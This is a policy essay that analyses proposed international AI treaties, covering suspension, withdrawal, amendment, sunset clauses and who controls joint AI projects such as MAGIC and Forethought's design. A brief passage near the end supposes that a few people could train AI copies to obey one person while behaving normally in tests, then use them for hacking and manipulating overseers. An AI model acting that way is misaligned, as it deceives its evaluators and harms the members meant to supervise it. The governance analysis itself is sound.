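Every country that joins the EU accepts the jurisdiction of its Court of Justice and must not take disputes about EU law to another court. The losing government can't block a judgment, and the court can fine it for ignoring one. In June 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds.

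EU governments can sue each other but rarely do. The Commission usually brings the case, so a small country doesn't have to confront a large one alone. Malaysia would benefit from a similar arrangement, in which an independent official investigated its complaint against the United States and took the case to court. That official shouldn't be the Director-General, who might need American support for a second term.

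EU judges, like WTO judges, can be appointed only if all member governments agree. But each EU country proposes one judge, and judges normally stay until their successors take over, so if a government blocked every appointment, the court would keep its ageing judges.

The EU's member states are close allies, yet they have given their shared court almost no jurisdiction over foreign and security policy. The United States and China are therefore unlikely to let a new court stop a military strike. They might accept one that rules on refused training runs, exemptions and the conduct of inspections, and that can award compensation after a wrongful Protective Action. Because those rulings would come after the event, they wouldn't delay an urgent response to a real danger.

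## Checking when a member can be suspended or expelled

A government that loses a case may ignore the ruling, as Hungary did. The other members may then want to take away some of its rights. Suspension temporarily removes rights such as voting, while expulsion ends membership.

Both powers can punish cheating, but a majority can also use them to get rid of opponents. Suppose eight members of a fifteen-seat council vote as a bloc. They win every ordinary vote but are two short of the ten they need for a two-thirds decision. If a simple majority can suspend a member, and suspended members no longer count towards the total, a bloc of b members on a council of n can give itself two thirds:

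suspensions needed = n − 1.5 × b

If a 15-member council appoints the Director-General by a two-thirds vote, a bloc of eight can make the appointment alone once three other members are suspended, because it then has eight of the twelve remaining votes. A treaty can prevent this by requiring ten votes however many members the council has suspended.

A majority can also pack the body that decides. When the League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939, only seven of its council's fifteen members voted in favor, and three of those seven had joined the council the day before. The Soviet Union had invaded Finland, so the case against it was strong, but the same method would work against an innocent country.

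### Membership as a condition for owning chips

In most organisations, an expelled country loses its seat and its vote. Under the MIRI drafts it would also lose the right to AI hardware. Article I of both texts allows only parties to "own or operate AI chips" that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Article VI adds a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-parties. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason for countries to join. It probably is, but it also means that a country loses far more if it loses its membership.

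Members would also need the agency's authorisation to sell a non-member any advanced chips other than AI chips. The drafts define an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Factories introduced that process around 2011, so the definition covers the processors in modern phones and laptops. It is unclear whether the rule applies to a chip already inside a finished phone. An excluded country could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, although the drafters mention banning that too.

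Exclusion would also expose a country to attack. Only members can seek approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Under the drafts' presumption about unauthorised development, a week-long university experiment that was routine before expulsion could therefore become evidence for a Protective Action.

### Suspension without a suspension clause

Because so much depends on membership, the drafts should explain how a country can lose it. None of the fifteen articles in either MIRI draft provides for suspension or expulsion. The 2023 compute-cap treaty has no such clause either, but it doesn't reserve chips for its members, so exclusion would matter less.

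The gap gives members little protection, because the MIRI councils can reach much the same result by other means. Under Article XI, a council that finds a violation can order the country to give up AI hardware. If a council ordered Indonesia to surrender 20,000 H100 chips, worth about $600 million at 2025 prices, Indonesia would lose the main benefit of joining. It would remain a member and would still have to admit inspectors and restrict its researchers. Article XI doesn't require the penalty to match the violation, and it leaves open who receives the chips and whether Indonesia ever gets them back.

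*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September text, requires ten votes from a full council to exempt one training run from the limits, but only eight to take away every AI chip in a country.

Under Article VII, the owner of a site must switch off its chips if the technical staff decide that current methods can't show what the chips are doing, even without a violation. This is sensible when the staff are honestly uncertain, but the rule has no time limit, and staff who wanted to harm a country could keep finding fault with its monitoring equipment. Article VI similarly requires chip factories to stop production until the agency accepts their tracking. In the November draft, the United States or China could veto either decision.

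The two countries on the council in the November text could also add an expulsion clause at any time, since they can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Under the September text, the country facing expulsion could block such an amendment by itself.

In January 1962 the Organization of American States excluded Cuba's government by fourteen votes to one, with six abstentions, even though its charter had no rule on suspension. Mexico objected for that reason. Since a member can be excluded without a clause that allows it, drafters who worry about abuse should write a strict one.

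Christoph gives more detail on penalties. For the worst violations, IAIGO would immediately cut off the violator's access to computing power and restrict its trade in AI hardware. An independent panel would hear appeals within thirty days, and the violator could get the restrictions lifted after 24 months of full compliance under closer monitoring. The independent appeal and the process for lifting restrictions both improve on Article XI. But the rules refer to "entities", which seems to mean mainly companies and laboratories, and they don't deal with a member state's seat or vote. Two years is also a long time in AI. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, competitors would need only a ninth as much after two years.

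Cass-Beggs and colleagues want their safety protocol to apply to every country eventually, so that none can build AI that endangers the rest. Expelling members would work against that aim. But their design includes a mechanism for settling disputes, which could be used to consider a suspension.

### Suspension at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation

The table compares three existing rules with the MIRI drafts' order to surrender hardware.

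| Rule | Grounds | Who decides | Can the accused vote? | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article XIX | Persistent violation | General Conference, by two thirds of votes cast, if the Board recommends it | Yes | None stated |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Failure to fix a compliance problem by a deadline | Conference of all members, by two thirds of votes cast, if the council recommends it | Yes | Compliance |
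| EU treaties, Article 7 | Serious and persistent breach of the EU's values | All the other governments find a breach, then a qualified majority suspends rights | No | Governments can change or end the suspension |
| MIRI drafts, Article XI | Any violation | Executive council, by majority (September) or consensus (November) | Yes, if it sits on the council | None stated |

None of the three existing rules allows expulsion. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly forbids it: a member "shall not be deprived of its membership". The MIRI drafts borrow from the convention but leave out both this sentence and the paragraph on suspending a member's rights.

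Under Article XIX of the IAEA's Statute, a country loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions, unless the General Conference accepts that it couldn't pay. Suspension for violations is a separate power, which the agency has been very reluctant to use. The Board found Iraq, North Korea and Iran in breach of their obligations, but the General Conference suspended none of them.

The 1982 dispute over Israel's credentials began as an attempt to suspend Israel. Its opponents fell short of the required two-thirds majority, so they turned to the credentials vote, which needed only a simple majority. The UN General Assembly had used the same method to keep out South Africa in 1974, after three vetoes in the Security Council blocked its expulsion. An AI treaty could close this loophole by limiting the credentials check to whether delegates represent their government.

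In April 2021, the members of the chemical weapons organisation voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. Syria kept its membership and all its obligations. The organisation's investigators had concluded a year earlier that the Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The executive council then gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved, and Syria missed the deadline.

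The procedure had clear grounds, a warning, a limited penalty and a condition for ending it. But the result depended on how the members treated abstentions. Syria's critics won 85% of the votes cast but had the support of only 64% of the countries taking part, so they would have fallen four votes short if abstentions had counted as opposition. Such a rule is a good way to protect an honest Director-General from dismissal, but in this case it would have protected a government that had used nerve gas.

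The suspension didn't make Syria cooperate. For much of the next two years, Syria held up talks by refusing a visa to one of the organisation's experts. But after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities inherited Syria's membership and its duty to admit inspectors, so the organisation could resume work without negotiating a new agreement.

### Why the EU's Article 7 stalled and Russia's expulsion didn't

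The EU's procedure has two main stages. In the first, four fifths of the member governments, not counting the accused country's, can declare a clear risk that the country will seriously breach the EU's basic values, such as the rule of law. This now takes 21 of the other 26. In the second, all 26 must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists before a qualified majority can suspend the country's voting rights.

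The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, over political control of the courts, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to block a finding against the other, so neither case could pass the second stage. In the Polish case, ministers held hearings but never voted, even on the first stage. The Commission closed that case in May 2024 after a new government promised reforms.

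If suspension requires a unanimous vote of every member except the accused, one reliable ally can block it. Barring both accused countries from voting would have solved this problem in the EU, but a majority could then open cases against several opponents just to remove their votes. Requiring a large majority that two allies can't block is safer. The EU made more progress with a separate budget law, under which governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds by qualified majority in December 2022.

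The Council of Europe acted much faster against Russia. It suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and expelled it on 16 March, the day after Russia announced that it was leaving. An earlier suspension, of Russian delegates' voting rights in the organisation's parliamentary assembly, was less effective. The assembly imposed it after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and lifted it in 2019, after Russia had stopped paying its dues, although Russia still held Crimea.

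Russia's expulsion also hurt people who had done nothing wrong, because Russians can no longer complain to the European Court of Human Rights about anything their government did after 16 September 2022. The court still rules on earlier events, but Russia ignores its rulings.

The WTO has no general power to suspend or expel a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the EU and others individually withdrew normal trading terms from Russia, but it kept its seat and its right to block decisions made by consensus. An AI agency without a suspension clause might work the same way, with each government deciding whether to stop selling chips to a member. A majority could not then take away a member's say in decisions, but the few countries that control the chip supply could in effect suspend any member they chose.

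### Keeping inspectors in a suspended country

The strongest reason not to expel a dangerous country is that other members need to see what it is doing. A treaty can't bind a country outside it, so an expelled government could send the inspectors home and keep its chips. With 100,000 H100s working at half speed, it could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in less than six hours. Refusing to sell it more chips would not affect the ones it already had. If the agency removed the chips first, expelling the country would add little.

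A cheating member that keeps its full rights can vote on inspections of its own sites, and if it sits on the November council, it would keep receiving everything the agency learned about others. Suspension can stop it from voting, receiving confidential reports and getting new chips while inspections continue. Supporters of expulsion can reply that the threat of losing all access to chips might deter cheating better than the loss of a vote, but suspension keeps most of the deterrent and gives governments something to try before a military strike.

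As a further protection, each member of an AI agency could sign a separate inspection agreement that would stay in force after its membership ended. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, but its duty to accept safeguards came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a separate agreement, which stayed in force. Inspectors remained at its main nuclear site, with limited access, until the end of 2002.

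A sound clause for the September council might begin by requiring written notice of the alleged violation and the evidence for it. The country would have two weeks to answer before three independent judges, and the council could vote only if they found the violation proved. The accused country would not vote. Eleven of the other fourteen members, from at least three regions, would have to agree, so that a group of rivals couldn't suspend or expel a country alone. Making the power this hard to abuse would also allow four members to protect a guilty ally.

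The council would first stop a country's new chip deliveries and its access to other members' secrets. If that failed, it could suspend the country's votes, and it could order the surrender of hardware only as a last resort. In an emergency, it could halt deliveries for thirty days while the judges heard the case. Every suspension would end once inspectors confirmed that the country had fixed the problem, and would lapse after six months unless the same majority renewed it.

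A clause that bars the accused member from voting on its own suspension wouldn't work on the November council, because its rival would be the only voter left. The agreement could let all the parties decide instead, but the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries suspend them. They would probably accept a clause that applied only to other countries.

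## Checking how members can leave and how the agreement is reviewed or ends

A member that the agency treats badly can leave, try to get the agreement changed, or hold out until it lapses, without waiting for the council to order a suspension. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) compares negotiating these exits to discussing divorce before a wedding.

Members' right to leave restrains an agency even when nobody uses it, because a Director-General who knows that members can leave has a reason to treat them fairly. But a government can also leave in order to build forbidden AI, which is what the drafters mostly worry about.

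Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on treaties, countries are presumed unable to withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. There are exceptions if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, as Finke explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

### Withdrawal terms compared

| Agreement | Notice | Reasons | What the departing country gives up |
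|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Six months | Written statement | Nothing |
| Both MIRI drafts | Twelve months | No statement | AI chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Written statement | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Written statement | Nothing |
| WTO | Six months | None | Its trade rights under WTO rules |
| EU, Article 50 | Two years, unless the sides agree on another date | None | Its rights as a member; the sides negotiate the rest |

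Finke's survey gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of that treaty requires three.

The two weapons treaties and all three AI texts use almost the same test for leaving. A country may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country itself judges whether this has happened. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states, which describes a change of policy as much as an event. A country that believed an AI agency was spying on its companies could therefore leave without proving it.

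Both MIRI drafts omit the requirement that a withdrawing country give its reasons in writing, which one sentence could restore. With it, a country could still leave but would have to say publicly what went wrong. If three members left within two years and all complained about the same inspectors, the others would know what to investigate.

EU members need no reason to leave. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after the other governments agreed three times to extend the deadline. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country can take back its notice, without anyone's permission, at any time before it leaves. This is a useful protection, since governments and public opinion can change during the two-year notice period.

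The right notice period depends on why countries are expected to leave. Finke has in mind a law-abiding member that sees a country outside the agreement acquire enough chips to catch up. Finke recommends four months' notice so that members can respond in time, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. Scher and colleagues worry more about a member that leaves to build superintelligence itself, so they propose twelve months' notice to give the agency time to remove that member's hardware.

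### Leaving without the chips

Notice alone would give other countries little protection. A country that left with 100,000 H100 chips and ran them at half speed could train a model with about 4 × 10^26 operations in its first ninety days outside the agreement, nearly 400 times the limit in the MIRI drafts.

Article XV of both drafts requires a departing country to move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory or permanently disable them. The country must also help the agency certify that it can no longer train or run dangerous AI. Other countries may still take Protective Actions against it under Article XII after it leaves.

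Scher and colleagues write that these measures go beyond what they readily found in other withdrawal clauses. The UN Security Council set a partial precedent in 2009, when it encouraged countries that export nuclear material and equipment to reserve the right to demand them back if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That right belongs to the supplier and covers only what it supplied.

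Under the November text, the United States and China approve who takes control of the chips. If a country with 200,000 H100s withdrew, the council could give those chips, worth about $6 billion at 2025 prices, to American and Chinese companies, and Article XV doesn't require anyone to pay for them. The United States and China, which can change the rules, would then profit from driving another country out. Requiring a fair price for the chips, or storing them in a neutral country, would remove that incentive.

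Destroying the chips also makes it hard for a country to reverse its decision to leave. General treaty law lets a country revoke a notice of withdrawal before the notice takes effect, but this is of little use if a new government takes office in the eighth month and the chips have already been destroyed. Inspectors could seal the chips first and destroy them only in the last month of the notice period.

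The same terms barely bind the two most powerful members. Article XV doesn't remove a departing country from the council, which decides by consensus. If the United States gave notice, it could veto every proposed destination for its own chips for the next twelve months. It would still have a duty to cooperate, but China could enforce that duty only by acting outside the council, which in the worst case would mean attacking a nuclear power.

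The drafters mention stronger methods that they chose not to include. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or new chips could need regular licences from several countries to keep working. These methods might hold even a superpower to the exit terms, but they would also let one country disable another's hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute.

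When the MIRI team discussed the agreement online, one reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and doubted that any superpower would give up power it could never take back. One of the drafters replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area and didn't "have much confidence in the particular withdrawal terms", which they expected governments to negotiate at length. The drafter added that members would have little reason to leave, because those afraid of superintelligence would deny chips to outsiders and might disrupt their AI projects. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that members will leave in order to race, but a member that has to leave because the agency mistreats it would face the same treatment.

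### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea is the best argument for making an AI agreement hard to leave. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste, and in March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said it had only one day left to wait. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

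Other governments still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was legal. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (April 2026) counted North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties and described its withdrawal as legally contested. The dispute has made little practical difference, because North Korea kept its reactor, its plutonium and its scientists. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA applied only while it belonged to the treaty, so North Korea claimed that leaving also ended its duty to admit inspectors.

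Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions didn't stop North Korea, and their exit terms are meant to leave a departing country with nothing to build on. But a government that has decided to build a forbidden weapon probably won't hand over its equipment because a treaty requires it. The clause would be more useful as a warning, but neither draft sets deadlines within the twelve-month notice period. If a country had to list its chips within thirty days of giving notice and seal half of them within ninety, a refusal would reveal its intentions while other members still had nine months to react.

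The threat of losing chips also works best on countries that import them. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of ControlAI's plan, argues that governments often leave treaties that no longer suit them, citing North Korea, the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's withdrawal from a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It predicts that China will have less reason to stay in an AI treaty as it learns to make its own advanced chips, and recommends adding rewards for members, such as a share in the profits from safe AI. If that is right, the exit terms might stop deterring China within a few years, though they would still bind Chile or Kenya for decades.

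### Who can change the agreement

A member that can't realistically leave depends on getting bad rules changed. Under the November draft, only the council can amend the agreement, and it must do so by consensus. Other parties may send recommendations through the Director-General, but the council "is not obligated to adopt them". The council must circulate its own proposals with an explanation, but the draft sets no comment period and no delay before an amendment takes effect.

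*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September text, goes to the other extreme and requires every party to accept an amendment. Any party can propose one, but a third of the parties must agree to consider it. Under a second route, silence seems to count as consent, because a change recommended by the council passes unless a party rejects it within ninety days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same rule, but only for technical and administrative changes to its annexes. The September text doesn't clearly include that limit, so a country with a small foreign ministry might accept a change to the treaty's main articles just by missing the deadline.

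Requiring unanimity for amendments protects members from new burdens, but it also makes bad rules hard to change. If the agency abused a power that the September treaty gave it, one country that benefited could block an amendment to fix the problem. The drafters say they follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty doesn't require unanimity. Its amendments need a majority that includes all five recognised nuclear powers and every member of the IAEA's Board, and they bind only the countries that ratify them.

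Amendments to the Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, also bind only the countries that accept them. This rule is the least demanding for a country that objects, but it would work badly for a training limit. A country that rejected a lower threshold could keep training at the old one while methods improved, and developers would move there.

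All members can discuss such problems at review conferences. The 2023 compute-cap treaty requires one every year in Geneva, partly to reconsider the training threshold, though it sets no voting rule. The November draft has one every three years. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. The technical body can adjust the threshold in the meantime, so the long interval matters more for complaints about the agency than for the threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need shortening.

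The November conference can only assess how the agreement is working. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's conferences, held every five years, have a similar role, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. The November conference would have more influence if the agency's auditors reported to it and the council had to answer each of its recommendations in writing within ninety days.

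### South Korea objects to an amendment

Suppose South Korea has joined the November agreement and has 200,000 H100s in monitored data centres. The council then adopts an amendment that requires every cluster of more than 1,000 chips to move to the United States or China, on the grounds that inspectors can watch a few large sites more easily than many small ones. That reason is plausible, but the amendment would also give the US and Chinese governments physical control over the computing that South Korean companies depend on.

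South Korea can recommend a different rule, which the council may ignore. It can raise the matter at the next review conference, which could be almost three years away and has no power to change anything. It can also complain formally, but the complaint would go to the council that wrote the amendment. If none of these works, South Korea has to obey the amendment or leave the agreement.

Leaving takes twelve months, during which the amendment still applies, so South Korea would have to send its large AI clusters abroad anyway. It would then also have to give up its smaller clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The drafts define advanced chips broadly enough to include most of what Samsung and SK Hynix produce. Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, or roughly $142 billion. The country would lose control of its largest clusters whether it stayed or left, but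 leaving would also take away its biggest export industry.

In practice, South Korea could bargain because it makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and neither superpower would want its factories to close. A country that only buys chips would not have this leverage.

The IAEA's Statute treats a country in this position much better. Two thirds of the members can adopt an amendment that binds everyone, but a member unwilling to accept it may withdraw by written notice. A country that withdraws keeps its reactors, and its existing safeguards agreements stay in force.

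The November agreement could adopt a similar rule. An amendment would take effect after ninety days unless a third of all parties objected. A country that couldn't accept the amendment could leave on easier terms, keeping its factories and chips as long as inspectors stayed. A government that wanted to race might use a trivial amendment as an excuse to leave, but it would gain little with inspectors still in its data centres.

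### When the restrictions end

Both MIRI drafts are of unlimited duration. In the body of their report, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control, and experts would have to agree that the methods work. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. None of these conditions appears in the agreement itself, so no country could invoke them, and either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force even after all the conditions were met.

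One defence of this vagueness is that nobody can yet describe what proof of safety will look like, so it makes sense to leave the decision to better-informed people. None of the agreements in Finke's survey names conditions under which the whole agreement would end. But the survey also includes a warning that someone may spend money to keep an AI agreement in place after development has become safe. Finke finds ways to manipulate several possible conditions:

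- If the limits end after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep them can cause an accident.
- If a panel of experts decides, its members may be more or less cautious than the governments that appointed them, which could make governments reluctant to join.
- If the limits end when a joint AI project starts and a particular country must take part, that country can keep them in force by staying out.

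Under the 2023 compute-cap treaty, the future agency may lift the ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build superhuman AI safely. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, which *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes as a moratorium. But the twenty years is a goal for the measures, not an expiry date for any power. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends less on an end date because, as *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains, development would continue until safety institutes found the risks unacceptable.

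Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend those years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

### The case for and against a sunset clause

A sunset clause ends an agreement or a power on a set date unless members renew it. It requires the agency's supporters to make the case for continuing, rather than leaving it to people who think the restrictions are no longer needed to persuade the council to act. Members can also demand reforms in return for renewal.

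The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a fixed initial term can work. After 25 years, a majority of its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and in exchange countries without nuclear weapons got stronger review conferences and new promises on disarmament. Many of those countries have since complained that the nuclear powers didn't keep their promises, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty end. Countries did not rush to build weapons as 1995 approached. South Africa gave up its bombs and joined in 1991, and China and France joined in 1992.

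Finke warns, however, that AI developers confident that the limits would end could prepare beforehand, for instance by expanding their capacity. They would also know exactly when to lobby governments against renewal. Preparing would bring quick gains, since a large data centre could pass the old limit within hours of its expiry. Any government that suspected its rivals of preparing would have a reason to prepare too.

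Repeated renewals are also risky for anyone who thinks the halt must last for decades. If n countries must all agree to each renewal, and each agrees with probability p, the chance of surviving r renewals is:

chance of survival = p^(n × r)

If the United States and China each had a 90% chance of agreeing to renew a halt every five years, the halt would have about a 43% chance of lasting 25 years, because both countries would have to agree at all four renewals (0.9^8). Finke assumes 33 members, China and the 32 NATO countries. If renewal required all of them to agree and each was 98% likely to do so, a single renewal would have only about a 51% chance of passing. These calculations treat each country's decision as independent, when in fact countries follow their allies. They still show why Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members decide.

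### What happened as the Iran deal and New START ran out

Critics of sunset clauses often cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, according to EUNPDC (2026), a European network of research institutes. Other limits ended after eight or ten years, and some monitoring was to last for 25. President Trump gave these expiry dates as one reason for leaving the deal in 2018.

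But Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and more than a decade before the main limits on enrichment would have expired. So the deal is weak evidence that countries race as an end date approaches, though it does show that distant end dates can reduce support for an agreement early on.

An expiry date in the Iran nuclear deal caused a rush to restore sanctions. Under the deal, a participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This power, known as snapback, was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it seven weeks earlier, on 28 August, and the Security Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for more time. Iran renewed its threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stopped carrying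 out a new inspection arrangement. An AI agreement should avoid letting its penalties expire before the limits they enforce.

A treaty can also expire before its members have agreed on a replacement, as happened with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the two countries used in February 2021, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but *After New START* (2026) reports that the two sides reached no such agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but no negotiations were under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*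 (2026).

The expiry of New START left US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warned that without an agreement each side would plan for the worst. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judged that both seemed ready to deploy more weapons, despite reports that they would keep talking. A simple way to renew the treaty might have helped, since both presidents claimed to want some kind of limits, but it might also have failed because Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

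If members failed to renew an AI agreement by its end date, its limit could rise gradually instead of disappearing. Tripling it each year, for example, would take it from 10^24 to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP after four years. Inspectors would stay, and governments would have time to negotiate. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would reasonably reject any automatic increase, because the limit could rise before anyone had solved the problem that justified it.

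They should find it easier to accept a sunset clause that covers only the agency's discretionary powers. Founders can also start with a temporary agreement, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did in 1964, but an AI agency could combine a permanent training limit with temporary powers. For example, the power to redefine forbidden research could lapse every five years unless two thirds of all the parties renewed it. The existing definitions would stay in force after a lapse, so developers would gain nothing by preparing for one.

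## Checking a joint project that builds advanced AI itself

Members can end an inspectorate's work by letting its powers lapse. A body that owned the world's strongest AI would be harder to stop, because it could keep using the AI after its members had withdrawn their consent.

The usual checks on an agency would also be weaker. A member can leave, but the AI could still be used against it. A court can rule against the leadership, but a cyberattack run by AI would probably be over by then.

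### When software replaces the staff

Leaders who want to abuse their power normally need help. When senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, they failed partly because an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. The head of an inspection agency who wanted to spy on Brazil would need engineers, analysts and translators, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist.

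The head of an AI project could give the same work to thousands of copies of a model. Whether the copies refused would depend on how the developers had trained them, and a few people might be able to change that training. They might even train the model to obey one person while behaving normally in tests. The project's leaders could then use it to break into members' computer systems, design weapons or manipulate the politicians who were supposed to supervise them. Countries outside the project would face the same danger and have no vote in the project.

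### The published designs

MAGIC would have a monopoly on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues would locate MAGIC at one highly secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore.

*A Narrow Path* proposes a joint research body called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. The plan's executive summary postpones building transformative AI until countries have prevented uncontrolled development and set up stable international oversight. The summary doesn't specify who would hold the body's model weights, approve its work, vote on its decisions or shut it down. It also doesn't list prohibited uses or provide for ending any monopoly.

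The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in 2023 for a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries, under multilateral oversight, to study AI safety and defences against dangerous AI. Each laboratory would presumably hold its own models. He set out principles for the network but did not specify voting rules or off-switches.

The most detailed design is *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought. It describes a project led by the United States with eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It also includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

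*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the Oxford blueprint, which Bengio co-wrote. It proposes a partnership without the United States or China. The members would be "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that can't afford to compete alone.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, published in 2026, would put most of the world's frontier computing power under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). Member states would keep the means to shut it down.

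| Design | Who holds the weights | Who approves training and use | Votes | Barred uses | Who can halt it | The monopoly later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | MAGIC, at its own site | World leaders and AI experts, in *Taking control* | No rule | No list, but outputs must pass safety checks | MAGIC itself | No end date |
| Forethought project | Nine founders, each with part of an encrypted copy | Members, by vote | United States 52%, other founders 15% together | Violating countries' sovereignty or persecuting people | Leaders of the founding countries | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
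| Oxford partnership | Founders decide | Appointed leaders, with member oversight | Founders decide | No list | No rule | No monopoly |
| IOCCR | IOCCR | IOCCR, with member oversight | Stronger penalties need more votes | Anything beyond safety work, defence and other approved purposes | About 30% of members | Members gradually regain computing power |

### Secrecy at MAGIC

MAGIC's founding paper proposes no board or voting rule, though it describes biometric locks, background checks and an isolated network in some detail. These measures would make it harder for outsiders to steal the AI but would do little to stop the people in charge from misusing it.

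Some of the rules could protect dishonest leaders. Staff would face prison for revealing classified information, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar work after they left. A researcher who objected to an order could not report it publicly or easily find another job in the field.

Members might not know what MAGIC was doing either, because it would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries. Hausenloy and colleagues have a good reason for this. A safety technique that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models much more capable if it leaked. But members could send a small team of inspectors with full access and a duty of secrecy, who could report misconduct without revealing such techniques.

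In *Taking control*, development goes ahead once world leaders and AI experts have found it safe and beneficial. The paper doesn't explain which leaders and experts would decide, or what would happen if they disagreed. The paper would also have MAGIC enforce the limit on everyone else, so MAGIC would investigate the laboratories that might otherwise compete with it. Hausenloy and colleagues leave enforcement to governments, which would check one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also separates the two jobs. An international agency would oversee AI, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would build it.

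### How many votes the United States would have

In Forethought's project, voting power would be proportional to ownership. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be shared among all countries in good standing, meaning those that haven't trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

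The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company that builds the AI or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes. The draft doesn't specify whether this means two thirds of all shares or only of those with votes attached, and companies' shares have none. If companies own c% of the shares and only voting shares count,

American share of the votes = 52 ÷ (100 − c)

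Once companies own 22%, the United States has two thirds by itself. It might have two thirds on the first day, before anyone has bought the last 23%, because 52 ÷ 77 is 67.5%. If all shares count, the United States is much weaker, because the nine founders together have only 67%. It would need every one of them to reach two thirds until other countries had bought in.

MacAskill's summary adds a condition that would largely solve this problem. Two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision, so any four could block it. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition. If governments signed the draft as written, the United States might be able to change the treaty without any ally's consent.

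The list of major decisions includes deploying a model to users, but not using it inside the project beforehand. The American majority could therefore use an unreleased model to search for weaknesses in German or Chinese networks and describe this as testing.

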